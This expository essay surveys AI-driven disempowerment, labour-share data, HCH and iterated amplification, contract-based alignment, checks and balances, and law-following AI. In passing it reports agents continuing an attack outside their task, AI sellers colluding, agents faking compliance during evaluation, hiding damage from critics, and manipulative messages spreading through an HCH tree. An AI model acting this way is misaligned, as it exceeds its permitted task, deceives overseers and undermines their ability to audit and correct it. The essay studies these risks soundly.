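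### Votes, shares and loyal machines

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for making AI agents liable for harm, answers this forecast by arguing that people who lose their jobs will still have the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct money to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and carry them out. This is possible, but it assumes that politicians choose to defer to AI, and voters could punish them for that while elections still work.

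People could also live on what they own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that property may not preserve power, citing Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911, so their decline is a better precedent for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. A bigger problem is that most people own too little to live on. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares owned by households.

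A more hopeful reply is that AI systems loyal to their users could make ordinary people more influential. In Olson's society of a million, someone who paid 100 to provide a public benefit got back only 1. If an AI system could read the draft law, write the objection and find allies for 50 pence, taking part would be worthwhile even for a selfish person. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their own proposals, but they argue that making each AI system loyal isn't enough, because competition can still push users into choices that none of them wants. For example, if two drug companies can each gain an advantage by skipping safety tests, loyal AI systems may help them skip the tests faster. Besides serving their own side, delegates would have to be good at making agreements that rivals can't break.

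### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance. People act on what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If people see machines taking over their jobs, courts and newspapers, fear of losing control to AI could produce strikes, new parties and bans long before the control is gone. Jedlička expects the future to branch and reverse rather than move steadily in one direction, though the resulting conflict could be very destructive.

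This is a good objection to assuming that nobody will resist the changes in the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, though, and give reasons why it might fail. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens may also fall behind one that doesn't, so the most powerful countries could be those whose people have the least say. Noticing a problem also doesn't always lead to a quick solution. Americans noticed the deaths at Donora at once, but strong limits on air pollution took another 22 years.

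*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over society's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI is not enough to meet this definition. A country whose hospitals can't run without AI could still change how it regulates them, if its courts and parliament can enforce the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe how influence might decline but say much less about when the decline becomes irreversible, which they list as an open research question.

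The forecast also assumes that AI becomes able to do nearly all work while remaining under somebody's control. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the web forum LessWrong objects that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerously capable, and expects developers to lose control of it before mass unemployment matters. In that case gradual disempowerment would be less likely, but the outcome would be worse. If AI instead stays poor at some essential tasks, people who can do them will keep their bargaining power and perhaps gain more.

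### The figures in late 2026

If the forecast is right, workers' share of income should fall, and in the United States it is falling. But several measures are called "labour share", and they give different numbers.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | about 58% in 1970 |
| Labour's share of output in non-farm business | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | 60% to 66% for much of the post-war period |
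| Labour's share of GDP, as Kulveit and colleagues give it | about 60%, in a paper from January 2025 | about 60% |

The 49.6% figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, which reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the country's income. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the figure for non-farm business, which is the lowest since that series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues took their 60% from the Penn World Table, an international database that counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for labour. Comparing their 60% with the 49.6% would wrongly suggest that workers lost ten points in under two years.

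Most of the real decline came before modern AI. Hindustan Times lists cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies as causes. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. AI may now be adding to the decline. Technology companies earn a growing share of all profits and employ few people. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff.

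Some of the fall in the labour share reflects how statisticians classify income. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds receive their earnings as business profits, which the Commerce Department doesn't count as pay. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* points out that national income includes the rent that homeowners would earn by letting their homes. Rental income rose by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68%. This difference helped to reduce the labour share, but it doesn't reflect machines replacing workers. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* adds that almost 17 cents of every dollar of income goes to replacing worn-out equipment, and that workers receive some of the profits through their retirement accounts.

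Even a perfect measure of labour's share of income would capture only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If the income that workers lose goes to human shareholders, some people gain power over others, but humans still control the money.

Employment figures may show more directly whether companies are starting to manage without people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This resembles what *The Intelligence Curse* calls "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring beginners and then automate progressively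 more senior jobs.

The missing jobs amount to about 1% of American employment, assuming the old trend would have continued. Higher interest rates and companies' rapid hiring just after the pandemic could also explain part of the gap, and the researchers present AI only as a possible cause.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. This measures replacement more directly, but only at one company, which builds the technology and has strong reasons to adopt it early. The figure shows how much labour AI supplied, but people still chose and supervised that work, so it doesn't measure how much control they gave up.

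### Measuring control itself

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment in individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, push them into value judgments that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might let an AI system write their comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment might not express their view.

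The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users rated these conversations more highly than average, which is worrying because developers train models partly on approval, a proxy that may reward some of the behaviour users would later regret. Some users did regret sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one told Claude "it wasn't me".

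*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a stricter measure for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = V(alone) − E[V(actual behaviour)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without the adviser. The other term is how well they can expect to achieve those goals after acting on its advice for some time. An investor who could have earned 100 alone but now expects 90 has a score of 10. The paper sets aside the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants. This is a serious omission for culture, because changing what people want is one of the main things culture does.

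*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index for whole societies. It is a weighted average of four numbers: how much popular content people create, how much of what people see is chosen by people, how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. With equal weights, a country that scored 60%, 20%, 90% and 70% would get 60% overall, which would hide the fact that machines already choose most of what its people see. Each country would also set its own weights, so a government could improve its score by changing them.

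Kulveit and colleagues want to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts currently treat what AI earns as income for the company that owns it, so they look the same whether the owners direct their AI systems closely or just collect the money.

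## Proposals to build or govern AI like an institution

Researchers also draw on institutions for ideas about making AI safer. Some want to build a powerful AI system that works like an enormous organisation of well-meaning people. Others want laws, norms and rival powers to restrain AI as they restrain companies and governments.

### An organisation made of one person

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary machine called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person, say Hannah, can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. Using it is like asking a copy of herself, who can ask further copies, and so on. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to define a person's "enlightened judgment".

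Suppose a city asks Hannah whether to close an old bridge.

1. Hannah asks three copies how likely the bridge is to collapse within ten years, what repairs would cost, and how much a closure would disrupt people's lives.
2. The copy with the question about collapse asks three more copies what the last inspection found, how heavy the traffic is, and how often similar bridges fail.
3. The copy with the question about the inspection gives each section of the report to another copy, who looks for damage.
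4. The answers travel back up. "Deep cracks in two supports" becomes "the bridge is weakening", then "a 5% chance of collapse", which Hannah weighs against the answers about cost and disruption.

Each copy reads only part of the material and does only a small piece of the work. If each copy asks three questions, a tree that goes twenty levels below Hannah contains more than five billion copies. If Hannah is careful and kind, so is every copy. The hope is that the whole organisation would be far more capable than any person while still pursuing what she wants.

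Nobody can run such an organisation, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train an AI system to approximate one. The system starts by answering at random, so the person answers some easy questions alone and the system learns to copy those answers. The person then splits slightly harder questions into parts, gives the parts to copies of the system, and combines their answers. The system learns to give the combined answer in one step, which prepares it to handle parts of still harder questions. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree, but the person does only the work at the top.

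In this method, the goal comes from how the person splits questions and weighs the answers, so nobody has to write down a proxy score that the system might maximise at the expense of what the person wants. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the tests don't show whether people can split real questions.

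### Errors, indivisible problems and persuasive answers

Small mistakes have many chances to add up in a large organisation. If each step has a 1% chance of error and a single error ruins the result, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time and a thousand-step task almost never does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a remedy that worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The system split the puzzle into tiny steps, had a language model answer each one several times, discarded suspicious answers and took a vote. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

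This is possible because a majority of nine independent voters, each wrong 1% of the time, is wrong only about once in 80 million steps. But the voters must make different mistakes, and copies of Hannah would share her blind spots. Each move in the puzzle also has a clear right answer, unlike the question of how much disruption a safer bridge is worth.

Other problems may not split into smaller tasks. Yudkowsky asks how copies who each work for one day, starting with only basic arithmetic, could invent a technique that depends on advanced calculus. They might manage it by following written instructions, as clerks could carry out a computer program by hand. But none of them would understand what the organisation was doing, so their good intentions couldn't guide it. Something similar happened on a small scale in Shen and colleagues' news task, where a programmer who had never heard that misinformation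 was to be limited devised a plan to maximise it.

Christiano agrees that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. In his view, a system goes wrong when a process inside it optimises for the wrong thing, so the aim is to add capability without adding such a process. That is possible only if people can divide difficult thinking into parts they understand.

A bad answer can also spread because it is persuasive. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If only one copy in a million did this, a tree of five billion would produce about five thousand such messages, and the most persuasive would be the most likely to reach Hannah. Nobody would have intended this, just as nobody set out to make the gym's phone menu confusing. Defenders of HCH reply that conflicts of interest cause many failures in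 real organisations, and that copies of one person would have few such conflicts. That is an advantage, but even small start-ups whose staff share a goal have trouble coordinating.

Early experiments with people were discouraging. A relay in late 2018 had 103 volunteer programmers work for ten minutes each on mathematical problems that one programmer could have solved alone in 20 to 90 minutes. In 48 hours of total work, they started 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because nobody found a mistake in a single line of code in their ten minutes. The experiment had no comparison group, and practice might have helped.

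The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a more careful test with film reviews. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the method accepted a claim only if every step looked sound to the judges.

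Judges who saw a claim without an argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true. It also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and classified 69% of all claims correctly. But Ought chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the data, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Some facts also didn't fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Only the full review made clear that they were immature adults.

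*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an open question which tasks people can usefully split. One response is to divide supervision among experts in different fields instead of splitting the task. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), experts who can't identify the right answer rule out wrong ones in their own field. A heart specialist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but can rule out heart disease. Teams of AI agents now split very large jobs successfully, but their most impressive results, such as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, come from work that a machine can verify, where HCH is needed least.

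### Instructions that leave things out

An organisation can rely on people without spelling out everything it wants from them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) begin by observing that contracts always have gaps. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for 200 dollars doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People can't foresee every case, and describing all those they can would cost too much. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide once they know more.

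Their main example is a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. After the worker signs, someone puts a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it. Breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. Law and shared norms have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term, so it takes the shortest route and knocks the vase over.

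A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore don't want designers to build in one community's values. They want an AI system to predict whether the community would condemn an action in its context, and to count that condemnation as a cost. With invented numbers, the robot's choice might look like this:

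| Route | Points for boxes | Chance of condemnation × cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the vase | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Through the vase, ordinary boxes | 60 | 90% × 50 = 45 | 15 |
| Through the vase, urgent medical equipment | 60 | 5% × 50 = 2.5 | 57.5 |

The robot walks round the vase in the ordinary case and goes through it in the emergency, although nobody wrote a rule for either.

Predicting what people would condemn now looks easier than getting an AI to give that prediction enough weight. Most of the OpenAI agents that realised the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task carried on anyway. An AI should also predict what people would think if they knew everything, because a robot that minimises the criticism it actually receives has a reason to hide a vase it has broken. Children learn something similar when they come to feel guilty about things nobody saw them do.

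*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to language models and adds that norms differ between communities and change over time. A model that suggests a bar for the evening gives bad advice where alcohol is forbidden, and one trained mostly on text from before the pandemic may treat remote work as unprofessional.

They also borrow from welfare economics for cases where a model serves groups with different needs. Suppose one version of a model scores 90 for helpfulness with a majority group and 40 with a minority, while another scores 84 and 60. If the majority makes up 80% of users, the first version has the higher average, 80 against 79.2. A developer who cares most about the worst-served group would choose the second. Pareto efficiency doesn't rank either version above the other, because each is better for one group.

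Stanczak and colleagues leave the technical details to later work, so their paper offers an agenda more than evidence that these methods work. Its most useful addition is a warning against treating a model's instructions as a contract that developers must finish writing. Developers who do this may overlook that most of the people affected never took part in the negotiation. The paper proposes giving those people a repeated say in what models should aim for. This would make the gaps in the instructions an opportunity for democracy, but only if companies give up some control over their products.

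### Checks and balances for machines

Norms restrain people partly because others can enforce them. Constitutions also divide power so that no official can do much alone. This works when each branch needs the others, none is strong enough to ignore them, and their members have different careers and loyalties. An AI developer could copy this by having one system propose an action, a second approve it, and a third hold the passwords needed to carry it out.

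Whether dividing work among AI systems makes AI safer depends on how different the systems are. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful plans and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful plans get past both. If the checkers are copies that miss the same plans, 10% still get through. Models from different developers should do better than copies, although they learn from much of the same writing. Dividing the work also fails if one system is capable enough to deceive or persuade the others.

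Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes testing such arrangements by putting matched populations of AI agents under different institutions. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) uses this kind of design to simulate a political system run by AI agents, varying the voting system, the charter the agents must follow, and whether an AI mediator guides their debates. Such experiments can find good rules for agents of similar ability, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when one agent is far more capable than the rest.

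Rivalry has the same weakness, and it also depends on rivals not colluding. Human cartels often collapse because members cheat one another or former employees talk to regulators. AI agents may find collusion easier, as Anthropic's pricing experiment suggests. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a system outside the agents, made up of public rules, automatic detectors, penalties and permanent records. The agents may have any goals, as long as they don't benefit from harmful coordination.

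Suppose two AI sellers earn 1,600 each when they compete and 1,800 each when they collude. Collusion earns each of them an extra 200, so it becomes unprofitable once the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 200. If regulators catch half of all collusion, a penalty just above 400 is enough, but if they catch only 5%, it must exceed 4,000. More capable agents will probably be harder to catch and may have more to gain, so the penalties would have to keep growing. Penalties would not deter a system that could take control of them.

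Auditors are responsible for detection, and they need honest records, enough expertise to understand them, and independence from whoever they inspect. Part of this is easier with AI, because a developer can record everything an agent does and rerun the same agent in the same situation a thousand times, which no auditor can do with a chief executive. But *Institutional AI* warns that capable agents can fake compliance during evaluation, and auditors may need other AI systems to understand what a highly capable one is doing.

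Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking for a sign of good alignment that a badly aligned AI system would lose something by faking. A system's willingness to ask for human decisions might be such a sign, because a badly aligned system loses more by its own standards than a well-aligned one when people overrule it. They add that a clever system could exploit this by asking only about choices on which it already agrees with people.

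Liability deters people because they fear losing money, freedom or their reputation. An AI agent has no savings and can't usefully go to prison, so courts would mostly have to punish its owner or developer. Liability gives these companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works badly for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, because it can lose only what it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, though no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes that AI researchers fear.

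### AI that obeys the law

A different approach is to train AI agents to refuse illegal orders, so that safety depends less on punishing anyone afterwards. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that an agent should refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit the person it works for. Human employees already have this duty. The law of agency assumes they remain responsible for their own crimes, which stops employers from profiting by having someone else commit them. In Köbis and colleagues' experiment, people cheated much more when they could set a vague goal for a machine, which suggests why the same duty would be useful for AI.

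The proposal spares developers from having to decide what is good. Legislatures have already settled many disagreements, at least for now, and courts can fill the gaps. But law was written for people, who are few and slow compared with AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that acts that are harmless when a person does them may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A resident has a right to ask a council for its records, but a million agents asking on the same morning could bring the council to a halt. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that to an AI system.

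LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue in *Learning from Learning Machines* that an optimiser under explicit rules, whether a company or an AI system, tends to end up at the edge of what the rules allow. Suppose a factory may release 100 tonnes of a chemical a year, and each tonne it doesn't clean up saves it 1,000 dollars. If its only goal is profit, it will release exactly 100 tonnes, even if the chemical starts to harm people at 60. If the law is mistaken, such a company will therefore do as much damage as the law permits. LaCroix and Bengio take companies' lobbying against regulations as evidence that many companies are already at the legal limit.

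Their remedy is to rely more on broad principles, such as doing no harm, which people interpret case by case. They argue that neural networks succeed at tasks like translation because they learn patterns that nobody can write down as a short list of rules, and that morality may be similar. Broad principles would close many loopholes. But the analogy is imperfect, because a neural network learns from an enormous number of examples, while a court decides relatively few cases, often years after the event. Until a court rules, a company or an AI agent may not know what the principle forbids.

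An AI system that always obeyed the law would also enforce bad laws that human police officers and clerks sometimes refuse to enforce. Laws may also fall behind AI, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence on its own. Legal obedience would probably make AI agents much safer in countries with good laws and working courts, but it offers little protection from a government that uses AI to take control of the laws and courts.

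### Aligning AI and institutions together

An AI system can faithfully serve a badly aligned institution, so Edelman and colleagues propose *full-stack alignment*, which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time.

One proposal for markets is to create intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much those customers benefit. An intermediary might pay a gym for keeping its members fit instead of for collecting their fees. A gym paid this way would gain nothing by making it hard for absent members to cancel. But it might start to turn away people who are hard to keep fit, because any measure of benefit is still a proxy.

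One proposal for government is to use AI representatives that understand citizens' values well enough to negotiate for them at the speed of AI. This could help people correct a fast-moving company in time. But it would also hand more decisions to machines, and the proposal leaves open how the representatives could stay legitimate when people can't supervise them in real time.

One objection to full-stack alignment is that people disagree about values. Edelman and colleagues answer that it sets rules for what counts as a value without imposing one idea of a good life, much as grammar sets rules for sentences without determining what people say. Their best evidence comes from moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tested on questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

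A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when giving advice. Some people who at first wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible against abortion ended up suggesting considerations such as whether a girl considering an abortion could talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph to identify the values people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

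That is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject. But the participants were deciding what a chatbot should say, not whether abortion should be legal, and people may accept defeat more easily when less is at stake. The method also filters out slogans and ideological positions. Someone who believes that scripture settles the matter could reasonably complain that the interview replaced their value with a milder one.

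Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that any society has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue, and that some people will inevitably disagree with the result. Full-stack alignment therefore requires people to accept a procedure for settling disagreements about values, even if they never agree on the values themselves. Voters in a stable democracy usually accept such a procedure even when they lose, but rival governments often don't. A moral graph gives neither side a reason to accept a result that would reduce its power.
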